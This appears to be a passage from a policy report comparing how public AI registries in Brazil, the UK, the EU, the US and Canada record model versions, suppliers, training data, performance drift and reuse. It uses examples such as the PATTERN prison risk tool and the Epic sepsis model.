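In the EU's database, a version number can go only in the identifying reference that a provider may add to the trade name. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke requires this reference to be "unambiguous" and to make the system traceable. A provider that enters a version number there and changes it with every release will give an auditor what the test requires, but a provider that enters one product code for all releases would seem to comply too. The status field doesn't show version changes, because it records only whether the system is on the market or in service, no longer so, or recalled. A system remains "in service" when its provider replaces one version with the next.

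Annex IV of the AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to give the system's version, explain how it relates to earlier versions, and describe relevant changes over the system's life. The provider keeps this documentation and does not publish it in the database. However, outsiders can see a dated copy of the provider's declaration of conformity in the database entry. If a substantial modification led to a new declaration, its date would mark the change, but the date would not reveal smaller updates.

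The American inventory has no field for a model's name or version. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 32 possible fields, and the only date among them is the day the use began. Agencies may remove the column of identifying numbers from the public file, which makes it harder to follow an entry from one year to the next. They must report a retired use as retired in one more inventory and may then leave it out.

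### The supplier and the model underneath

Public bodies often buy tools from companies that built them with another company's model. If the underlying model is at fault, you can't identify it from the seller's name.

Brazil's resolution addresses this most directly. A court that withholds a tool's code must name the tool's components, with their versions and suppliers. For a tool built on a rented language model, this would meet most of the test. The rule is weaker for judges who subscribe to a commercial assistant themselves, which the resolution allows when their court offers no tailored tool. They must report their use to the court, which passes the information to the supervising committee, but the resolution leaves the details of that report to further rules.

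Under the British guidance, when a company sells a tool containing a model and data from another firm, the department should "ideally" explain which organisation is responsible for which part. Each model in a tool should also have its own section in the record.

The EU's form has fields for the provider and a description of the system, but none for the underlying model. Here too, the information exists elsewhere. The provider's technical documentation must cover any third-party pre-trained systems and how the provider used or modified them. The developer of a general-purpose model must separately document its release date, its architecture and the provenance of its training data.

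American agencies report whether they bought or built a system, what it is called and who supplied it, but one entry may cover several products. In its 2024 inventory, the Department of Justice combined its reporting on the software its lawyers use for litigation, even though the tools varied in their AI features, purposes and contexts. A defendant can't tell from a combined entry which product sorted the documents in a case.

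### The training data

The UK form is again the most detailed, asking about the content, size, origin and sensitive attributes of the data behind each model. The American form has a single box for any data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model, which combines the data that shaped the model with the data an agency used to check it. The EU's entry will briefly describe the data and inputs a system uses, which a provider could do without mentioning the training data.

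Brazil requires courts to keep a copy of each dataset behind the relevant versions of the models they develop, so that auditors can examine it. If the files are too large to store for long, a court may plan to delete them, but it must keep each dataset for at least one year after it becomes obsolete or changes. This is a stronger rule than requiring a description of the data, although outsiders can't open the copies.

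| What the outsider needs | Brazil's courts | UK record | EU database | US inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | On the case system's main screen | A field for each model | The system's trade name | No field |
| Version | On the same screen | A field for each model | Only if the provider includes it in the reference | No field |
| Supplier | If the court doesn't deposit the code | A field for the supplier and its role | The provider's details | A vendor field |
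| Underlying model | If the court doesn't deposit the code | A section for each model | No field | No field |
| Training data | Copies that the court keeps for auditors | A section on the data for each model | No separate field | One box, shared with test data |
| Position on a past date | Only if the court kept its old lists | Archive of dated records | No required archive | Yearly files, if someone kept them |

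### What the entries contain

A registry form can have the right fields and still not produce useful answers. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* individually lists the US central bank's 38 uses of AI. For the 15 still in development or being acquired, the supplier and data fields contain only "n/a". Federal Reserve Board staff built the systems behind another 21. The remaining two are purchases, and neither entry names the company.

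One of the purchased systems processes recordings from body cameras worn by agents of the Board's inspector general. It transcribes speech and detects faces, screens and licence plates to be blacked out. The Board lists it as generative AI, in a pilot since 1 July 2024. It entered "Third Party Vendor" in the vendor field and "None" in the data field. The model must have been trained on some data, so "None" presumably means that the Board supplied none of its own.

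A lawyer who disputes a transcript from October 2025 would learn from the registry entry that an AI system may have produced it and that a person must approve each transcript before it counts as final. The entry also refers to a privacy assessment, which might give more detail. Unless it does, the lawyer would not know the supplier, the model, or whether the version used in October was the same one used at the start of the pilot.

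The other purchased system is an assistant that has answered employees' questions about their benefits since March 2025. Its entry gives "Benefits Manager" as both the vendor and the system name. The data field refers to documentation on the thrift and retirement plans. These are probably documents the assistant consults, since they contain too little text to train a language model on their own.

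The entries for the Board's own models are better. One model sorts community banks by risk to help set how intensively examiners review them. Its entry lists the Board as the developer, October 2023 as the start date, and two regular bank reports as the data. A bank reading the entry could not tell which years of reports the Board used, or whether staff had re-estimated the model since 2023.

Comparing yearly files doesn't settle such questions either. An index of commercial real estate has the same identifying number in the Federal Reserve's 2024 and 2025 inventories, so an outsider can match the two entries. But both entries describe the index's purpose and output in the same words, which could be the case even if staff had rebuilt the model in between.

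Sometimes it isn't clear which file of a registry is current. The page for EPA's *2025 AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) offers a spreadsheet dated 4 May 2026 and a version for other software dated 7 April, so two people who download the inventory on the same day may get different contents.

Like the Federal Reserve, some other agencies fill in the vendor field with a description instead of a name. The *Federal AI inventory · Companion register*, a website that republishes part of the federal data, reproduces 115 completed vendor fields. Its notes warn that some contain phrases such as "Vendor proprietary" and "AI Service Provider", so a count of completed fields would overstate how many identify a vendor.

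The British guidance has a subtler gap in its worked example, a fictional council's tool for allocating school places. Y-Admissions, version 4.1, applies the admission rules. Z-NET, a proprietary neural network, estimates each child's travel time to school and feeds the result to Y-Admissions. The example includes the fact that Z-NET receives updates with newer data, but omits its version number and developer.

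If parents in that council appealed because of a wrong travel time, the record would give them the version of a model that had not produced it. The guidance tells departments to complete a section for every model, so a record that followed it would be better than the example. But officials filling in an unfamiliar form are likely to copy the example, which leaves out the component that is hardest to check.

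Canada's register has similar gaps on a larger scale. According to Das and colleagues, external vendors supplied about 156 of its 409 systems (38.1 per cent), and Microsoft alone accounted for 46. The register gives no data source for about 100 systems (24.4 per cent). The fields they list include the developer, vendor, status and a date, but no version. An auditor could use the register to find the 46 Microsoft systems, but not to learn whether they run the same model.

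### A description can't be run

An entry could contain the right version number and still leave the auditor unable to check a score, because the auditor can't run the model from a description alone. With the model file, the auditor could rerun the claimant's data, then change one fact, such as whether the claimant receives a disability benefit, and see whether the score changes. They could also run the old and new versions on the same thousand files to find out which people only one version would have selected.

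Very simple models are an exception. A logistic regression consists of a short list of weights, so anyone can rebuild it exactly from a document that gives all of them, along with the code that prepares the data. A neural network may have billions of weights, too many to list in a registry entry.

Besides the model file, the auditor needs the software that prepares the inputs, the settings and the claimant's data, all as they stood on the day the model was used. A generative model may give a different answer each time, so running it again would show the range of answers it tends to give, and not necessarily the one the caseworker saw. The auditor would still learn far more from this than from a paragraph about the model's purpose.

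Sinapses was meant to solve this problem by storing the models, but courts don't have to deposit protected ones, and the council is turning the platform into a catalogue. The resolution has a rule on how long courts must keep datasets but none for models, and its list of good security practices includes removing models once they are useless or obsolete.

Suppose a court replaces a model in June 2026. It could delete the old model immediately and, if the dataset is too large to store, delete that in June 2027. Until then, engineers with the dataset and the code could train a substitute for the old model, which would probably behave similarly but might differ in borderline cases. An appeal can easily last longer than a year, so the dataset could be deleted before the appeal ends.

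In the United States, agencies share models separately from the inventory. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* commits the Board to sharing its custom code, including models and their weights, where the rules allow. Staff search the inventory for code to consider releasing. All 21 in-house uses in the 2025 file include custom code, but no entry links to a public copy. There may be good reasons for this, since a bank that could run the Board's risk model could adjust its reports to suit it. A confidential archive of old versions would avoid that danger, but the inventory has no field to record whether one exists.

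### When the supplier changes the model

With a hosted model, the public body has no copy of the model. Its software sends staff requests to the supplier's computers, which return the answers. The supplier can replace the model at any time without the public body installing anything. The registry entry names the product, and that name usually stays the same when the model changes.

The US International Trade Commission, a small agency that investigates trade disputes, lists "M365 Copilot" in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* for sorting email and drafting documents, and Copilot with Teams for transcribing or summarising meetings. The Federal Reserve is less specific. In the field for the commercial product's name, it entered "External- Chatbots", which between 1,001 and 5,000 people use for drafting and summarising. The Commission's entries at least identify the supplier, but neither agency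 names the model, so the entries would remain accurate if the model changed.

Government Executive reports that 102 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory run a version of Copilot, which is a family of products rather than a single model. If one agency's use of Copilot led to an incident, the inventory couldn't show whether the other 101 uses were running the same model that day.

Agencies choose hosted products partly because vendors keep updating them. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said that using AI through vendors' platforms lets the central bank benefit from "ongoing improvements" and avoid maintaining tools that grow costly or stale, according to Banking Dive. But nobody at the agency then decides when a new version begins, and an official who doesn't know about a change can't report it.

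Suppliers that sell direct access to their models often let customers request a fixed, dated version. An agency that did so could put the version's identifier in its registry entry and update it after each switch. This works only until the supplier withdraws that version, after which nobody outside the company can run it. Office assistants seldom offer this choice, and some use different models for different requests, so even an up-to-date entry couldn't name a single version for a given day.

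For hosted models, the answer is more likely to come from a log of individual requests. If the software stored the model's identifier with each output, an agency could check years later which model produced a particular letter or summary, and the registry entry would only have to state that the log exists and who keeps it. This works only if the agency preserves the log. The US National Archives, which sets the rules on federal records, explains in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, output or audit trail counts as one depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision. Even if it does count, it may be "transitory" or "intermediary", in which case the agency can destroy it early.

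Brazil's rule leaves less to people's discretion, because the court's system must automatically record that a judge drafted with generative AI. If the council also required that record to include the model's identifier, an inspector could learn which model was used to draft a judgment without relying on anyone to update the registry.

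## Can a registry show that a model has drifted?

An auditor who knows which version of a model scored a claimant still doesn't know how well that version worked at the time. A model can get worse without being changed, either because it receives different cases or because the same facts start to predict different outcomes. France's benefits fund freezes its models for years, so even a registry that recorded versions perfectly would have shown the same version number from the launch of the 2018 model until its replacement.

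### Different cases and different meanings

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and the mix of prisoners it scores has changed. PATTERN adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and incident reports, which record breaches of prison rules. Its developers set the points by studying people who left prison in the fiscal years 2009 to 2013. Of these, 26.4 per cent had at least one incident report, according to the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. The agency's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) gives a figure of 39.2 per cent for people who left in fiscal 2019.

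Both figures leave out almost everyone who entered prison before September 2006, because an older classification form made their records hard to compare. Hardly anyone in the earlier group could therefore have served more than about seven years, whereas someone who left in 2019 could have served thirteen and had more time to collect incident reports. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that prisoners had become more unruly. Whatever the cause, a tool built on the first group scores a different mix of people in the second. Its scores may still be accurate, since an incident report might predict reoffending as well as it did before.

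The French benefits model's scores changed meaning when the reform of income declarations reduced claimants' errors. A household with the same income, work and family as before was now less likely to have been overpaid, but the 2018 model still gave it the same score. The fund kept using the model for about nine months after the reform had reached the whole country.

### What the usual index catches and misses

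Agencies can look for a change in their cases by comparing the scores a model gives now with those it gave when it was new. A common measure, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index. The agency divides the scores into bands, works out the share of people in each band then and now, and adds up one term per band:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

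Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed adds zero, and one that has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount, so movements in opposite directions can't cancel out. Suppose a benefits model once put 50 per cent of claimants in the low band, 30 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent in the high band, and the shares are now 30, 30 and 40 per cent.

| Band | Old share | New share | Calculation | Term |
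|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.30 / 0.50) = −0.20 × −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(1) | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.20 × 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Index | | | | 0.241 |

Analysts customarily treat 0.25 as the alarm level, so this shift would fall just below it. But the high band now has twice as many claimants, and if the agency investigates everyone in that band, it will investigate twice as many people.

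The alarm level is a rule of thumb, and the result depends on choices that an outsider can't see. If the agency merges the low and middle bands, the index for the same shift falls to about 0.20. The choice of baseline matters even more. If the shift happened in two equal steps over two years, and the agency compared each year only with the one before, it would get about 0.06 both times and might conclude that little had changed.

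The formula also works on a single input, such as whether a prisoner had no incident reports, one, two, or three or more. For this input, comparing the people PATTERN's developers studied with those who left prison in 2019 gives an index of about 0.12. That is less than half the alarm level, although the share with three or more reports rose from 6.2 to 15.4 per cent.

The index can't detect a change of meaning. Suppose a model flags 1,000 files a month, and inspectors find overpayments in 600 of them. Then a reform makes overpayments rarer. The model still flags 1,000 files and spreads its scores as before, so every term in the index is zero. But inspectors now find overpayments in only 400 files, so the share of correct flags has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, and the number of households checked unnecessarily has risen from 400 to 600 a month.

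Only the results of checks on a model can show that it has drifted, and those results can take years. PATTERN's reviewers count a person as reoffending if they are arrested or returned to federal prison within three years of release. Their August 2024 review therefore covers people released by September 2019, before the pandemic and more than two years before the current version of PATTERN came into use. The reviewers calculated these people's scores afterwards from old records.

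### What an entry would need

A registry entry that showed drift might read: "In January 2026, 60 per cent of version 2.1's flags were correct. The agency suspends the tool if the share falls below 50 per cent. At the last check, in September 2026, 40 per cent were correct, and the agency suspended the tool on 1 October."

This short entry contains a baseline result, a version, a metric, a threshold, the date of the last check and the action taken. A reader needs the baseline to tell whether 40 per cent was normal, and without a threshold the agency could decide afterwards that the fall was acceptable. The baseline should come from the agency's own cases, because results from elsewhere may not apply to them.

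| What an outsider needs | Brazil's courts | UK record | EU database | US inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline result | Only the results the court hopes for | Free text on each model's performance | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Only whether testing took place, for high-impact uses |
| Version | On the case system's main screen | A field for each model | Optional | No field |
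| Metric | No required field | If the department names it | In the instructions for use | No field |
| Threshold | No required field | No field | No field | No field |
| Date of last check | No required field | If the department adds it under maintenance | No field | No field |
| Action taken | Corrective measures, for high-risk tools | No field | Only withdrawal or recall | Only retirement |
| What triggers an update | A new phase or relevant version for high-risk tools; 12 months or a significant change for the public list | No binding trigger; guidance recommends reviews every few months | A general duty to keep entries up to date | The annual round |

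The EU's registration form is short, but providers attach each high-risk system's instructions for use to its database entry, except for policing and migration systems. The AI Act requires those instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind the figure, so readers will be able to use what the provider measured before the sale as a baseline. The Act also requires providers to monitor performance throughout a system's life, but they keep the results in their own documentation.

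In Brazil, CNJ's Resolution 615 requires courts to publish, through Sinapses, the conclusions of a high-risk tool's impact assessment, including any corrective measures. Courts must also review low-risk tools periodically to check whether changes in technology or context have raised their risk. These reviews cover drift in principle, but courts don't have to put the findings in the tool's entry.

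A rule that requires an update after each new version won't reveal drift, because drift doesn't produce a new version. A yearly deadline prompts the owner to look again, but the update will miss any change that appears and disappears between deadlines. If an agency retrains a tool every month, an annual snapshot can record at most one of that year's twelve versions.

The American inventory is also delayed. OMB required agencies to submit their 2025 lists by 22 December and publish them by 28 January. A tool retrained on the first of each month would have changed on 1 January, before the public could read about the previous version. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year, but it required only one such update, to show that they had met the April 2026 deadline for safeguards on high-impact uses.

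Brazil combines yearly reviews with a rule tied to new versions, but the version rule covers only high-risk tools. In the CNJ survey, courts classed 6 of the 157 projects as high-risk and had not yet assessed another 40.

### What public bodies report about monitoring

In the same survey, courts tracked performance indicators regularly for 32 of the 157 projects. Another 33 projects had indicators but no set interval for checking them, 44 were still developing them, and 48 had none. Yet 73 projects received regular updates, and only 12 had received none since launch.

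At most 32 of those 73 projects also had regular tracking, so courts were regularly changing at least 41 tools without regularly measuring how well they worked. Some of the 157 were pilots or still in development, when a lack of indicators is less worrying. But 92 were in regular use, and at least 60 of these had no regular tracking.

These figures are better evidence of upkeep than of drift. An indicator may count the hours a tool saves and not its mistakes, and an update may fix the screen layout without changing the model. The figures do show that courts would often have nothing to publish if a rule required them to publish monitoring results. Only 13 projects had public performance reports, and 53 had reports for internal use only.

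The American data consist of answers to one multiple-choice question, in which agencies state whether they have an ongoing process to monitor a high-impact use for harm to its performance and security, or to privacy and civil rights. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party website that rebuilds its register from OMB's official file, counts the answers for all 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported established monitoring for 40 of them and monitoring in progress for 87. For the other 318, or 71.5 per cent, they gave no answer.

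An agency may monitor a system even if it left the answer blank. OMB required an answer only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so some blanks are for pilots and planned uses, and the count may not include answers that agencies added to their own files around the April deadline. But some of the gaps were in deployed systems. FedScoop reported that when the Justice Department posted its 2025 inventory, none of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses had completed the required risk steps.

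The 40 positive answers are not very informative either. A yes might mean that analysts compare results with a baseline every month, or that someone would read any complaint the agency received. The form has no field for what the agency measures or what it last found.

### The successive versions of PATTERN

PATTERN has an unusually full public history because the First Step Act, the 2018 law that led the Justice Department to create it, also requires the department to review the tool every year and publish the review. Eligible prisoners whose PATTERN scores stay at minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days, instead of the usual 10. Those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before using their credits.

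The department released the first version in July 2019. After public comments it dropped two factors that critics thought worsened racial disparities, and in January 2020 the bureau began to score prisoners with version 1.2. Two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, then reviewed the tool and found errors in the department's published points tables, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). One item on the men's violence scale, for instance, carried twice the intended points. The version 1.2 the bureau was running therefore differed slightly from the version 1.2 the attorney general had approved. The bureau corrected its forms, which created version 1.2-R, and reassessed 1,745 people.

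The researchers also found mistakes in the data behind the tool. For example, the developers had counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed programme. When the researchers corrected the data, 37 of 60 possible item weights changed. A provisional version 1.3 moved 10.9 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women to a different risk level. Between 4 and 5 per cent crossed the line between low and medium risk, where the rules on credits change.

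A larger discrepancy appeared when the bureau used a computer to recalculate levels that staff had worked out by hand. More than 20 per cent of prisoners had a different level from the one staff had recorded. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021. It also changed the source of some items, for instance taking a prisoner's education from records updated daily instead of a form that could be a year old. The weights were still those of version 1.2-R, so anyone following the version numbers would have missed what may have been the biggest change in the levels prisoners received.

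The National Institute of Justice's December 2021 review presented the finished version 1.3, with new weights. The attorney general adopted it in April 2022 but changed some of the cut points, the scores that separate one risk level from the next. The bureau started using it in May 2022, and it was still the latest version in January 2026, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons*. Score sheets published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, date the new cut points to 7 May. Version 1.3 as first published and as the bureau uses it can therefore put the same person in different risk levels.

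Readers can check a risk level against the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*, which puts men with 6 to 39 points on the general scale at low risk and those with 40 to 54 at medium. PATTERN remains part of the bureau's procedures under its policy of 7 May 2026, *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*.

None of these revisions was a response to drift, though signs of it appeared in the annual reviews. The reviewers measure accuracy by how often the tool gives a higher score to someone who reoffended than to someone who didn't; guessing would give 50 per cent. The results were 75 to 79 per cent in the 2021 review and 74.5 to 77.6 per cent for people who left prison in fiscal 2019. On this measure PATTERN has hardly drifted, even though the people it scores have changed.

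Results for particular groups were less reassuring. Among men who left prison in fiscal 2014 and 2015, the general scale showed no significant difference between Black and white men with the same score. It overpredicted reoffending by Black men relative to white men by 2 per cent for those who left in 2016 and by 3 per cent for those who left in 2017. The reviewers thought this might be a trend. GAO reports that the August 2024 review found the overprediction had worsened for Black men and women and eased for Hispanic men. An overall accuracy figure in a registry would not have shown these differences, because a tool can keep ranking people well while its scores become less fair to one group.

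### What the Justice Department's inventory shows

According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the department's 2025 inventory lists PATTERN as a high-impact use of "agentic AI", or software that carries out tasks with some independence, and gives July 2025 as the start of its use. That date is hard to reconcile with the tool's history, because the bureau has scored prisoners with PATTERN since January 2020 and no known revision dates from July 2025. The "agentic" label doesn't seem to fit either, since PATTERN adds up points from a table.

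FedScoop attributes the entry to the department's "Office of Justice", apparently the Office of Justice Programs, which includes the National Institute of Justice. The entry might therefore describe a newer project connected with the tool, or an official may have filled in the form incorrectly. A prisoner's lawyer couldn't tell which from the label and the date, and one who took the entry literally would conclude that no such tool existed when the bureau scored a client in 2023.

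Even a correct entry would have shown very little of the tool's history. The form had no version field and only one date, so every yearly file could have given January 2020 and left out the move from version 1.2 to 1.2-R and 1.3. The Department of Justice is also slow to update its website. In April 2026, its inventory page still described the 2024 list and was dated 21 January 2025, although the department had posted the 2025 list months earlier.

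### Whether the results belong in the registry

One could argue that agencies should monitor drift themselves and that a registry should record only that they do so. The agency has the data, the outcomes and the staff who understand them. A number such as 0.24 means little without the bands and the baseline, and updating thousands of entries every month would be a lot of work for figures that few people would read. PATTERN partly supports this view. Its published reviews contain tables by sex, race and length of follow-up that no registry form could hold, and they exist because a law required them, not because of the inventory.

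An agency can truthfully report that it monitors a system while the system gets worse, and nobody outside can check the answer or learn what the agency found. PATTERN's overprediction for Black men became public because the reviewers had to publish their results. A "yes" in the monitoring field would have been equally accurate whether or not PATTERN had this problem.

A sensible compromise is for the entry to hold the date of the last check, the metric, the headline result and a link to the full report. This would take little work where a report exists, since OMB's form already has link fields for privacy assessments and source code. Where no report exists, an overseer would see the empty field and know where to start asking. Publishing the share of correct flags wouldn't show anyone how to avoid a flag, though agencies that look for fraud may worry about helping people evade detection.

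The date of a model's latest review would be useful even without the rest of the entry. When GAO reported in January 2026, the most recent review of PATTERN was from August 2024. A date field would have shown that the latest published review was seventeen months old, although the law requires the department to review the tool every year.

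## Does a registry make it safer to reuse a model elsewhere?

The same version of a model can work well in one office and badly in another on the same day. Suppose an official at a housing agency finds the French benefits model in a registry and considers using it to choose which tenancies to inspect. CNAF fitted that model to benefit claimants' files, so its results there are little evidence of how well it would work for tenants.

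Reuse could make government AI safer as well as cheaper. Agencies that share a model can split the cost of testing it properly, and staff at any of them may notice a fault. But they also share its assumptions, such as what counts as fraud or what score should trigger a check, and an error in it can affect all of them at once.

### Why a test result doesn't travel

Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of the benefit files that contain an overpayment and correctly clears 90 per cent of the rest. Office A, which developed the model, has overpayments in 20 per cent of its files. Office B adopts it from a registry, but only 2 per cent of its files contain an overpayment. Each office scores 1,000 files.

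| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Files with an overpayment | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of these) | 160 | 16 |
| Files without an overpayment | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong flags (10% of these) | 80 | 98 |
| All flags | 240 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 14% |

In Office A two flags in three are right, and in Office B about one in seven. For any other office, the result depends on the base rate, the share of its files that really contain an overpayment:

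share of flags that are right = (0.80 × base rate) / (0.80 × base rate + 0.10 × (1 − base rate))

The model has the same error rates in both offices. But Office B has so many correct files that the 10 per cent the model wrongly flags outnumber the few real overpayments. Office B wrongly checks six households for every overpayment it finds, while Office A wrongly checks one for every two. To match Office A's record, Office B would need a model that cleared about 99 per cent of the correct files while still finding 80 per cent of the overpayments.

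A registry entry could therefore be accurate and still mislead. If it reported only that two flags in three are right, caseworkers in Office B might treat a flag as strong evidence against a claimant when it is weak. Office B could work out how often its own flags are right if the entry gave the 80 and 90 per cent figures instead and the office roughly knew its base rate.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the 80 and 90 per cent stay the same. Suppose the model learned in Office A that households that change employer often are more likely to make mistakes in their declarations. In a region with a lot of seasonal work, many households that declare everything correctly also change employer often, so the model would clear fewer than 90 per cent of the households with correct declarations.

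Office B can check whether its flags are reliable with little work. If staff review 100 flagged files and find 14 overpayments, they know that Office A's result doesn't hold for them. Learning what the model misses takes more work, because staff have to check a random sample of all files, flagged or not. To find about 50 overpayments this way, Office A would need to check 250 files and Office B 2,500. Local testing takes the most work where the problem is rare, which is also where wrong flags are most likely to outnumber right ones.

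### A sepsis model that hospitals had to retest

Epic, an American supplier of patient-record software, provides hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported that the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't in 76 to 83 per cent of comparisons. In a 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and got 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

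Sepsis occurred in about 7 per cent of the stays. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model detected a third of the cases, and about one alert in eight was correct. So few alerts were correct partly because sepsis was uncommon, but a model that detected 80 per cent of cases and gave false alerts in 10 per cent of the other stays would still have been correct in about three alerts in eight. The Michigan team also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

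In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news site STAT. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the original version. Listing that version in a registry with the company's figures would have made it easier to find, but only a local test showed how poorly it performed in Michigan.

### What the rules require

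Brazil's courts have had the strictest rule against duplication. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020) banned courts from developing a tool with aims and results identical to those of an existing model or a project already under way. Courts also had to deposit their models in Sinapses and give each one an interface that other software could use. Another CNJ resolution, on the courts' shared digital platform, allowed overlapping software only in exceptional cases.

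Resolution 615 of 2025 only discourages such duplication, and a project still under way no longer counts. The resolution also directs courts to prioritize joint development and allows CNJ to offer public recognition, prizes or priority for funding to those that cooperate.

The softer rule is probably safer, because a ban pushes a court towards another court's tool even when its own cases are different. Resolution 615 allows courts to adopt only open-source or commercial tools that they can adapt to local conditions. Where technically possible, the data used to train and test a high-risk tool must suit the geographic, behavioural or functional setting in which the court will use it. An official who followed that rule would not rely on another court's test alone.

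In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), its memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to share custom-developed code across the government, including models and their weights, if the AI is in active use. The requirement applies whether an agency wrote the code or bought it. There are exceptions for legal or contractual restrictions, risks to security, privacy, rights or safety, and risks to the agency's own operations.

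The memorandum also tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of how well AI performs, but Office B would go wrong if it took this literally. OMB counts a significant change in a system's context, scope or purpose as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. For high-impact uses, impact assessments must explain how the agency will reassess the system after such a change. Agencies must also test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use. An agency that can't see inside a purchased model must query it and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

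These safeguards should catch Office B's problem if the agency labels the use high-impact and doesn't exempt it as a limited pilot. But the inventory has no field that connects the two offices' entries, so anyone comparing their results would first have to discover that both offices use the same model.

The EU's form requires a public body's entry to include the web address of the provider's entry, as the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke shows. An auditor could search for that address to find a system's many users.

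The link works only when the users share a product. If the housing agency took CNAF's published code, refitted it and put the result into service under its own name, the agency would be a provider with its own entry, and the provider's form has no field for the original system. Two companies that build products on the same language model would also have separate, unconnected entries.

EU law also ties a system to its intended purpose, which the provider defines, including "the specific context and conditions of use". A provider therefore warns the next authority if it names the population it tested, but not if it writes only "supports the selection of files for review". The user's form has no field for the system's accuracy on the user's own cases.

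In the UK, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) describes publication as limited to one record per tool, but says the main focus is the use case. These principles conflict when a tool has several uses. The policy gives the example of software that turns images into text. A department that uses it to digitise application forms must publish a record, because misreading some handwriting could affect whose application succeeds, but a department that uses it on archive documents does not have to.

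The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance has no field for linking a record to another body's record of the same tool. It has a field for the identifying number of any outside supplier, so a reader could group records by company. Departments can also attach a description of a dataset, which the guidance recommends particularly when several tools share the data. The same approach would work for a shared model.

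| Registry | Rule on sharing | Link between entries | What an entry shows about testing in the place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinapses | Courts should develop tools jointly and avoid duplicates | No required link to the original tool | A summary of the impact assessment, for high-risk tools |
| US inventories | Agencies must share custom code and models, with exceptions | None | Whether testing took place, for high-impact uses |
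| EU database | None | A public body's entry gives the address of the provider's | Summaries of impact assessments, with no field for local accuracy |
| UK repository | None in the standard | None, apart from the supplier's number | Free text on performance and on how well the data represent the people affected |

### How much sharing takes place

Brazil's ban did not produce much reuse. In CNJ's late 2025 survey, 83 of the 157 projects had begun between 2021 and 2024, while the ban was in force. Only 11 of the 157 had started in another court and been adapted. Courts developed 29 jointly with other courts or councils. Some projects may fall into both groups, so between 18 and 25 per cent of the total involved another court or council.

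Sixty-nine projects summarised documents and 45 included a chatbot, in only 43 courts, so there was plenty of scope for sharing. That doesn't prove that courts broke the rule, because summarising a criminal appeal may be a different job from summarising a labour claim, and a court could easily argue that its aims were not identical to another's.

Conecta, the council's scheme for putting courts' tools into a national portfolio, had accepted two projects and was reviewing five. Courts had no plans to submit 74 others, and respondents for 37 didn't know how to submit them. Some tools would also have been hard to move to other courts. Courts had connected 58 projects to one electronic case system, 25 to another and 21 to their own systems, and had built 43 without considering the judiciary's common technical standards.

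A court that did find a promising tool in the catalogue would often have found no information about its quality. Seventy projects had no performance reports, and survey respondents mentioned only seven test plans. Without results, officials can only choose a tool by its description. They may then have to gather all the evidence of its quality themselves, and building their own tool may not seem much extra work.

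In Canada, a chatbot called CANChat spread much faster. Federal staff use it for research and to draft emails and memos. iPhone in Canada's *Ottawa Tells Federal Workers* (2025) put the pilot at about 5,300 users in June 2025, and the Canadian news site The Logic later reported about 11,500 federal employees in 20 departments. Every employee of Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada has access, according to *SSC’s CANChat brings innovation to life at CIRNAC* by Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department. Its *Using CANChat* describes a plan to extend the chatbot in phases from July 2026 until it covers the whole government.

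CANChat spread because a central department ran it and offered it to others. The register didn't cause this, because thousands of staff were using the tool before the register existed. The Logic reported that Canada's government also planned a central unit to tell officials about similar AI work in other departments. The only project that a Brazilian court abandoned had passed its trial, but the Rio de Janeiro court decided to build its function into an existing tool. Officials who know about each other's projects seem to prevent duplication better than a list does, though a list could help a central unit do its job.

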